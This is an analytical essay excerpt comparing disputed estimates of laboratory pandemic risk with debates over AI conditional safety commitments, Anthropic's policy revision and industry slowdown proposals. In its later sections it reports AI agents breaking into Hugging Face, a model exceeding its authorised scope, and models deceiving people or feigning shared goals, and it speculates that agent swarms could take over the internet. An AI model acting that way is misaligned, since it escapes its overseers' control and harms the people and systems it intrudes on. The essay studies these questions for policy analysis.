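They then estimated that a pandemic might infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. Their published range for deaths is 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lowest inputs give about 17 million. The "2 million" is probably a misprint for 20 million, because only the larger number fits their expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year. They presented the calculation as an illustration for others to challenge.

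Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, said at a symposium in December 2014, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". The following month he published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same accident reports and calculated that an infection at his ten-person facility would spread to someone else far less often than once every 33 billion years.

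*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a description of Fouchier's figure as the time between laboratory-made pandemics. Like others, it compares the figure directly with Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but Fouchier's figure is for any onward transmission, and for one unusually secure facility. The estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. We can still trace that gap step by step, because Fouchier adjusted the same 5% to 60% range that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

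| Fouchier's assumption | Reduces the risk by | Reply from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, so count fewer than one | 4 times | A record of zero is compatible with a much higher rate |
| Count infections per person, for a staff of ten | 3.4 times | People with access spend very different amounts of time in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times | There are no data behind this number |
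| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 times | The past infection rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | The past rate already includes prompt treatment too |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 times | 5 to 8 times is more likely, if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100 times | There are no data, and someone must notice the exposure |
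| The virus spreads less easily in people than a pandemic strain | 2 times | The experiments were supposed to reveal the danger to people |

### How the reductions multiply

The first row shows that a clean record proves little. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) apply a statistical rule for events that haven't happened, under which the annual rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n after n years without an accident. For 2,044 laboratory-years this is 0.15%, not much below the 0.2% that Fouchier was trying to correct. They also point out that laboratory infections with viruses had happened in other countries and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

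Multiplying many reductions assumes that the protections fail independently. But drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can't reduce the risk of spread by more than a factor of ten. If we replace Fouchier's two factors of 100 with this single factor of ten and leave everything else unchanged, his 33 billion years become 33 million. If we also remove the reductions for equipment, vaccines and drugs, which Lipsitch and Inglesby thought arbitrary or already counted, the result is about 230,000 years.

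Accidents may also happen outside the protected laboratory. In three well-known incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), workers sent material out of secure rooms believing it was harmless or contained no dangerous strain. The sending laboratory's good cabinets and vaccinated staff could not protect people at the laboratory that received the material.

Fouchier's stronger point was that a virus adapted to ferrets might spread poorly, or cause milder disease, in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that this could reduce the risk, but thought it would also reduce the benefits. If only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets are dangerous to humans, the risk falls to a quarter of the original estimate. But if officials use the mutations in those strains to identify threats in nature, three of every four warnings will be false. Lipsitch and Inglesby also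 noted that Fouchier had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

No official averaged the two estimates, understandably, since the result depends heavily on the method of averaging. For the higher ends of both ranges, about 0.1% a year and one in 33 billion, the linear average is 0.05%, half of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure, while the geometric average is about one in six million. If a pandemic killed 20 million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year under linear averaging and about three under geometric averaging.

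Both sides wanted fewer people to die of influenza, and both judged risk by multiplying probability by harm. They disagreed about what the research achieved. Fouchier argued that natural pandemics, which arrive about every 30 years, are a far greater danger and that his research could help prevent them. If a laboratory adds a 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic, its findings must reduce the natural risk by about 3% to compensate, assuming that both kinds of pandemic are equally deadly. Under Fouchier's own estimate of the laboratory risk, a reduction of one part in a billion would be enough. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted to compare the benefits with what the same money could achieve in safer research. They also asked that people without a personal stake direct the assessment. Fouchier worked in the field and declared a patent on a related technique, so the two sides had different interests even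 where they shared aims.

### The funding pause and the assessment

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted 18 affected projects among more than 250 on these viruses at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Disease surveillance and vaccine development continued.

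For that small group of projects, the government in effect used the worst-case rule. It acted as though the higher estimates might be right and stopped the work by default until someone showed that it was worth the risk. The pause was easier to accept because it was narrow and supposedly temporary. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported it without asking for a permanent ban on everything it covered, although they already thought the risks of making bird flu more transmissible outweighed the benefits. But the pause applied only to American funding. By 2017, 14 laboratories worldwide were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*.

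According to the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2016), NIH commissioned a risk and benefit assessment from the company Gryphon Scientific and a separate ethical analysis. Casagrande (2016) presented Gryphon's results in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. The company compared modified viruses with natural ones instead of estimating the overall chance of a pandemic. It found that a modified influenza virus would be more dangerous than any known natural strain if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Every other combination of traits would pose less risk than the natural 1918 virus. Gryphon also concluded that theft and sabotage deserved as much attention as accidents. Deliberate acts that secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years would pose as much risk as all accidental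 infections.

Gryphon's client asked for an absolute risk, but Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the company couldn't provide one because basic data were missing. Human error was the largest source of risk, but the team found only one set of error rates measured in biological laboratories and had to borrow others, mostly from aerospace and nuclear power. Their models suggested that a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. This somewhat supports the objection that Fouchier relied too much on his equipment.

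Others nonetheless took an absolute figure from the assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reads it as implying a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic. The paper then doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. The final range looks like a result of the commissioned study, although the researchers who conducted it said they could offer only relative risks.

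Ritterson and Casagrande thought the lack of absolute numbers had left open how much risk was acceptable and distracted people from the policy decision. The earthquake regulators could compare a disputed hazard with a stated limit, but the pathogen reviewers had no agreed probability or threshold.

### Review case by case, and another pause

The White House published guidance for reviewing such experiments in January 2017. NIH ended the pause that December, when its parent department adopted a review framework. The framework required a panel to examine proposals for especially risky work before the department decided whether to fund them. Reviewers considered, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The framework set no maximum probability of a pandemic, leaving reviewers to judge what probability was acceptable.

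By 2023 the government was reviewing the framework for likely revision, as *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* notes. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a replacement policy, which they had 120 days to do. The order also ended American funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences research for up to five years. Like the 2014 pause, the order set no probability above which research must stop.

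The record since 2014 is weak evidence about whose estimate was better. If 14 laboratories each had a 0.1% annual chance of starting a pandemic, there would still be an 87% chance that none of them did so in ten years. Under Fouchier's estimate that outcome is almost certain, which makes it only slightly more likely. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) discusses a similar record of about 100 influenza laboratories with no reported infections in 20 years. Even that record is compatible with an infection rate as high as 0.15% per laboratory-year, by the rule of dividing three by the number of laboratory-years. The absence of a catastrophe is also disputed, because scientists still disagree about whether laboratory work caused the 1977 influenza epidemic or COVID-19.

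Smaller accidents are common enough to provide better evidence. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, 11 of which involved infections. None of the infected workers died or passed on the infection. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national system that also collected near misses. They cited an airliner that crashed near Washington in 1974, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped crashing. That crew's airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. Regulators then set up a system for reporting mistakes without blame. The biosecurity advisory board recommended a similar database for laboratories, but the White House guidance of January 2017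 did not include one.

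## Conditional commitments and pauses in AI development

AI companies and their critics, like the officials who reviewed pathogen research, have never agreed on the probability of disaster or on how high a probability they would accept. Since 2023 many companies have instead published conditional commitments, which name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. People who disagree about whether such a model will be built may still agree on what to do if it is.

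### A promise for optimists and pessimists

Karnofsky (2024) uses the term "if-then commitment" for a company's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. If necessary, the company delays the model until the safeguards are ready. His Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, presents the approach as a way to prepare for dangers that models did not yet pose, without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

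Under a responsible scaling policy, a company promises to stop developing its AI if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards do. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues for these policies. METR hoped they would appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. The first group gets a promise to stop when the danger appears, while the second expects that to happen late or never and so loses little by agreeing. METR did not expect voluntary promises to contain the risks, and called them a first step that should not replace regulation.

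With a good enough test, A and B could make this bargain without either changing its estimate. If the test were perfect, a promise to hold back after a flag would be worth 0.998 to A, more than the 0.96 that A expects from proceeding with no test. It would be worth 0.8 to B, who would otherwise refuse the project.

Hubinger, in *RSPs are pauses done right*, added that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, while scaling policies were a concrete proposal that could be adopted at once. Hubinger works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and published the first such policy in September 2023. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause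 training" if models outgrow the company's safety measures. By early 2026, eleven other companies had similar policies, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them.

### Objections from both sides

Some of the people most worried about AI thought the policies were too weak. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* lists their main complaints: the policies reduce the pressure for regulation, amount to a promissory note, and require worried people to prove that a model is dangerous, when developers should have to prove that it is safe.

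*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises a different objection, that the triggers have already been met. A commitment written in 2020 might have required companies to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things or come close, so the paper argues that companies should pause now. One could reply that people in 2020 expected such behaviour only from very dangerous systems, and have since learned that weaker ones show it too. That would be a fair reason to change a trigger, but a company that simply wanted to continue would give the same reason, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was sincere.

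Others worry that strict promises burden companies too much for the safety they bring. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, came to share part of this worry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that a rigid promise can force a company to put its effort into a precaution that turns out to matter little. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and their resentment can turn them against safety work in general. A would feel this way about the safeguards in the earlier example.

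### When the test gives no clear answer

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its latest model carried little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons, though it could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, but passing doesn't prove that a model would help anyone build a weapon. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

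A conditional commitment has to specify what the parties will do if a test is inconclusive. Suppose A puts the probability that a system is dangerous at 0.2% and B puts it at 20%. Their test is inconclusive for 60% of dangerous systems and 60% of safe ones, and always right about the rest. An inconclusive result leaves both estimates unchanged, so A and B still disagree about what to do.

| If the result is unclear | Value of the promise to A | Value of the promise to B |
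|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.98 | −1.48 |
| Hold back | 0.40 | 0.32 |

B would sign only if an unclear result means holding back, and A would then lose more than half of what it hoped to gain. So a poor test brings back the disagreement the promise was meant to avoid, this time as an argument about who has to prove what.

In 2025 Anthropic resolved the doubt in favour of caution, and the burden was manageable. The next levels looked much more demanding. The old policy did not define them in detail, but people generally took it to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. A report from the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, found that protection against the most capable of these attackers is "currently not possible". The company's leaders thought that within two years its models might well have the abilities that would trigger these requirements. Karnofsky saw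 no way to meet the expected standard in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

Karnofsky also says that staff felt great pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed the next line, because the policy would require a damaging pause if it had. He does not think they made any unreasonable calls. He had led the effort to change the policy, so he had an interest in showing that the old one worked badly. But his account fits the weakness already seen in A's promise to B, that whoever decides what counts as a flag can make the promise worthless.

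### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its policy that no longer implied it would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing safeguards in the first category and moves stronger protection against theft into the second. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

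Anthropic gave three reasons: unclear test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, governments had moved slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness, and a company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead.

Whether that last argument works depends on what a rival would do. Suppose A and B run a company together. B puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% if their company builds the system and at 30% if a less careful rival does. Success is worth 1 in total, whether one company succeeds or both do, and the risks are independent. The table shows B's expected values.

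| What the rival does | Company holds back | Company proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back if the company does | 0 | −3.0 |
| Builds the system only if the company doesn't | −5.0 | −3.0 |
| Builds the system whatever the company does | −5.0 | −7.8 |

Anthropic's argument assumes something like the middle row, where even B would rather proceed than let the rival proceed alone. In the bottom row, the company adds a second source of danger without removing the first, so B would hold back even if nobody else did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's efforts to lead also draw other companies into the race. If so, the bottom row may be more accurate.

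The top row shows B's preferred outcome, an agreement in which both companies stop. Karnofsky doubts that such an agreement was available. He says the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by anyone else as an opportunity. A rival with A's credence would behave this way, since it expects to gain 0.96 by proceeding and nothing from a joint pause. The competition may therefore come partly from a disagreement about probabilities, with the rival racing because it thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

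Anthropic revised its promise on its own, without bargaining with the people who had relied on it. Karnofsky says that no change in his view of the danger prompted the revision, and that he did not think current systems posed a high risk of catastrophe. Competition and unclear evidence seem to explain the decision better than a new estimate of the risk.

Some of those who had relied on the promise felt misled. The old policy had always contained an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. A later version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic nevertheless gave people the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on his post recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic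 Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has more or less replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

Williams and Freund were also critical at first but came to see the revision more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because they think the company was unlikely to pause anyway. But they point out that a pause would have alarmed people in a way that a report admitting to high risk will not, and that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic also still assesses its own work in most cases, because the policy requires outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances.

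The old policy did lead Anthropic to build better defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have built them otherwise. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. B might agree but object that an achievable goal may not be enough to make the project safe.

### After the Hugging Face incident

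Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not expect any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Within months, some companies had stopped work for other reasons. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

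OpenAI tied these decisions to evidence about its own systems. It could make them without anyone else's agreement and without settling how likely AI is to end civilisation. A model that exceeds its instructions is a problem for the company that sells it, even if everyone there shares A's view of catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The other was that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like the one at Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

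Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that the evaluators could check safety practices during and after training. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This step needs government support because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

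He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If research halved the probability of catastrophe every year, two years would lower B's credence from 20% to the 5% threshold. As in Bostrom's model, the value of waiting depends on how fast research reduces the risk.

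### Who agreed to what

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei on the need to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

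Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance. This suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wants a slowdown only if China cannot use it to overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A government that thinks it is behind would probably refuse to slow down on those terms even if it shared B's fears.

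At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), describes a voluntary agreement that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei later noted that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump could sign it while still objecting to a slowdown, because better inspection need not slow anyone down. The signatories agreed on measures they could all accept but left out the hardest question, which was how fast to develop AI.

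According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from the evaluator METR have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's new models as employees since mid-October. Mowshowitz says that the access falls short of what the companies promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. METR still saw enough of Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This outside estimate is evidence for one of Amodei's two concerns.

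### A shared number as a trigger

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a trigger that would be easier to measure than a dangerous ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text, with lower values being better, and OpenAI tracks its logarithm. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives log values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that companies agree not to go below a set value until they reach a specified milestone in monitoring their models.

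The trigger for another if-then commitment is a number that a company can read during training, before anyone knows what the model can do. This would avoid the long arguments over biology tests and let researchers set a limit on abilities they haven't thought to test for.

Critics doubt that perplexity scores can be used to set AI safety limits. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who was more favourable. They were unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

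Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. Companies that agree on the measure may still disagree about the limit, for the same reason that A and B disagree about the project. A would let the score fall a long way before stopping, and B would want to stop soon. They could choose a number in between, but that would not help them determine how dangerous a model with that score would be.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

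On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

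A delay of this length has some value for B but doesn't change B's decision. If research halves the risk every year, six weeks lowers B's credence from 20% to about 18.5% and raises the value of proceeding from −3.0 to −2.7. For A, that value rises by only 0.003. The cost to Anthropic is hard to judge. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it had gone public, so investors did not obviously treat the delay as a sacrifice, though one day's trading can have many causes.

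Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to improve later models. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes this as a limit on AI improving itself. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every company, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Competition probably explains much of the difference, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, and a law would make them wait too.

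The law Amodei outlined would require risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, and a halt to models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would restore something like the promise Anthropic withdrew in February and extend it to everyone. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though he would stop if he came to believe they couldn't.

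Amodei also objects to treating the danger as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully people build the technology. This is a fair criticism of the original choice, in which A and B could only proceed or hold back. Once they can add safeguards, each assigns a separate probability of catastrophe to each plan. They may then disagree about how much the safeguards help, which seems to be what Amodei and his critics disagree about. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice can make the risks very small.

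Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, only competition divides him from the people who want a pause. Otherwise, they also disagree about how dangerous AI is or how much its benefits are worth, and an agreement with China would not settle that.

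### Measures that help whoever is right

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest a way to act without settling how likely catastrophe is. They argue that AI will probably spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They worry that a policy designed for one view of AI can make things worse if that view is wrong. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies might help if the models are like nuclear weapons, but if they are more like ordinary software, it concentrates power and leaves society dependent on a few systems that could fail.

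Both sides can support measures like Anthropic's repair of more than 18,000 security faults in its own systems, because these repairs help defend against ordinary criminals as well as rogue AI.

Resilience lowers the loss from a catastrophe, while safeguards lower its probability. Suppose A and B could spend 0.1 to reduce the loss from 19 to 3. Proceeding would then be worth 0.89 to A and 0.10 to B, so both would accept it. But A would expect the measure to save only 0.03, which is less than it costs. To be worthwhile by both estimates, a measure with the same effect would have to cost less than 0.03.

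People who fear extinction have a more serious objection. If B thinks the worst outcomes would leave no survivors, B would expect better hospitals and more secure networks to reduce the loss only in milder cases, and so would still want some way to stop the project.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups still disagreed about how soon such systems might arrive. But both thought that companies should be more open about their work, that governments should be able to follow what happens inside these companies, and that nobody should put current AI systems in charge of critical decisions. They also agreed that it would be bad if a company secretly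 let AI improve itself rapidly.

Embedded evaluators would serve several of these aims, and people can support them even if they expect different findings. One side may hope to catch a dangerous system early, and the other to show that there isn't one. If the evaluators report something alarming, the two sides will still need a rule for who can stop the work.
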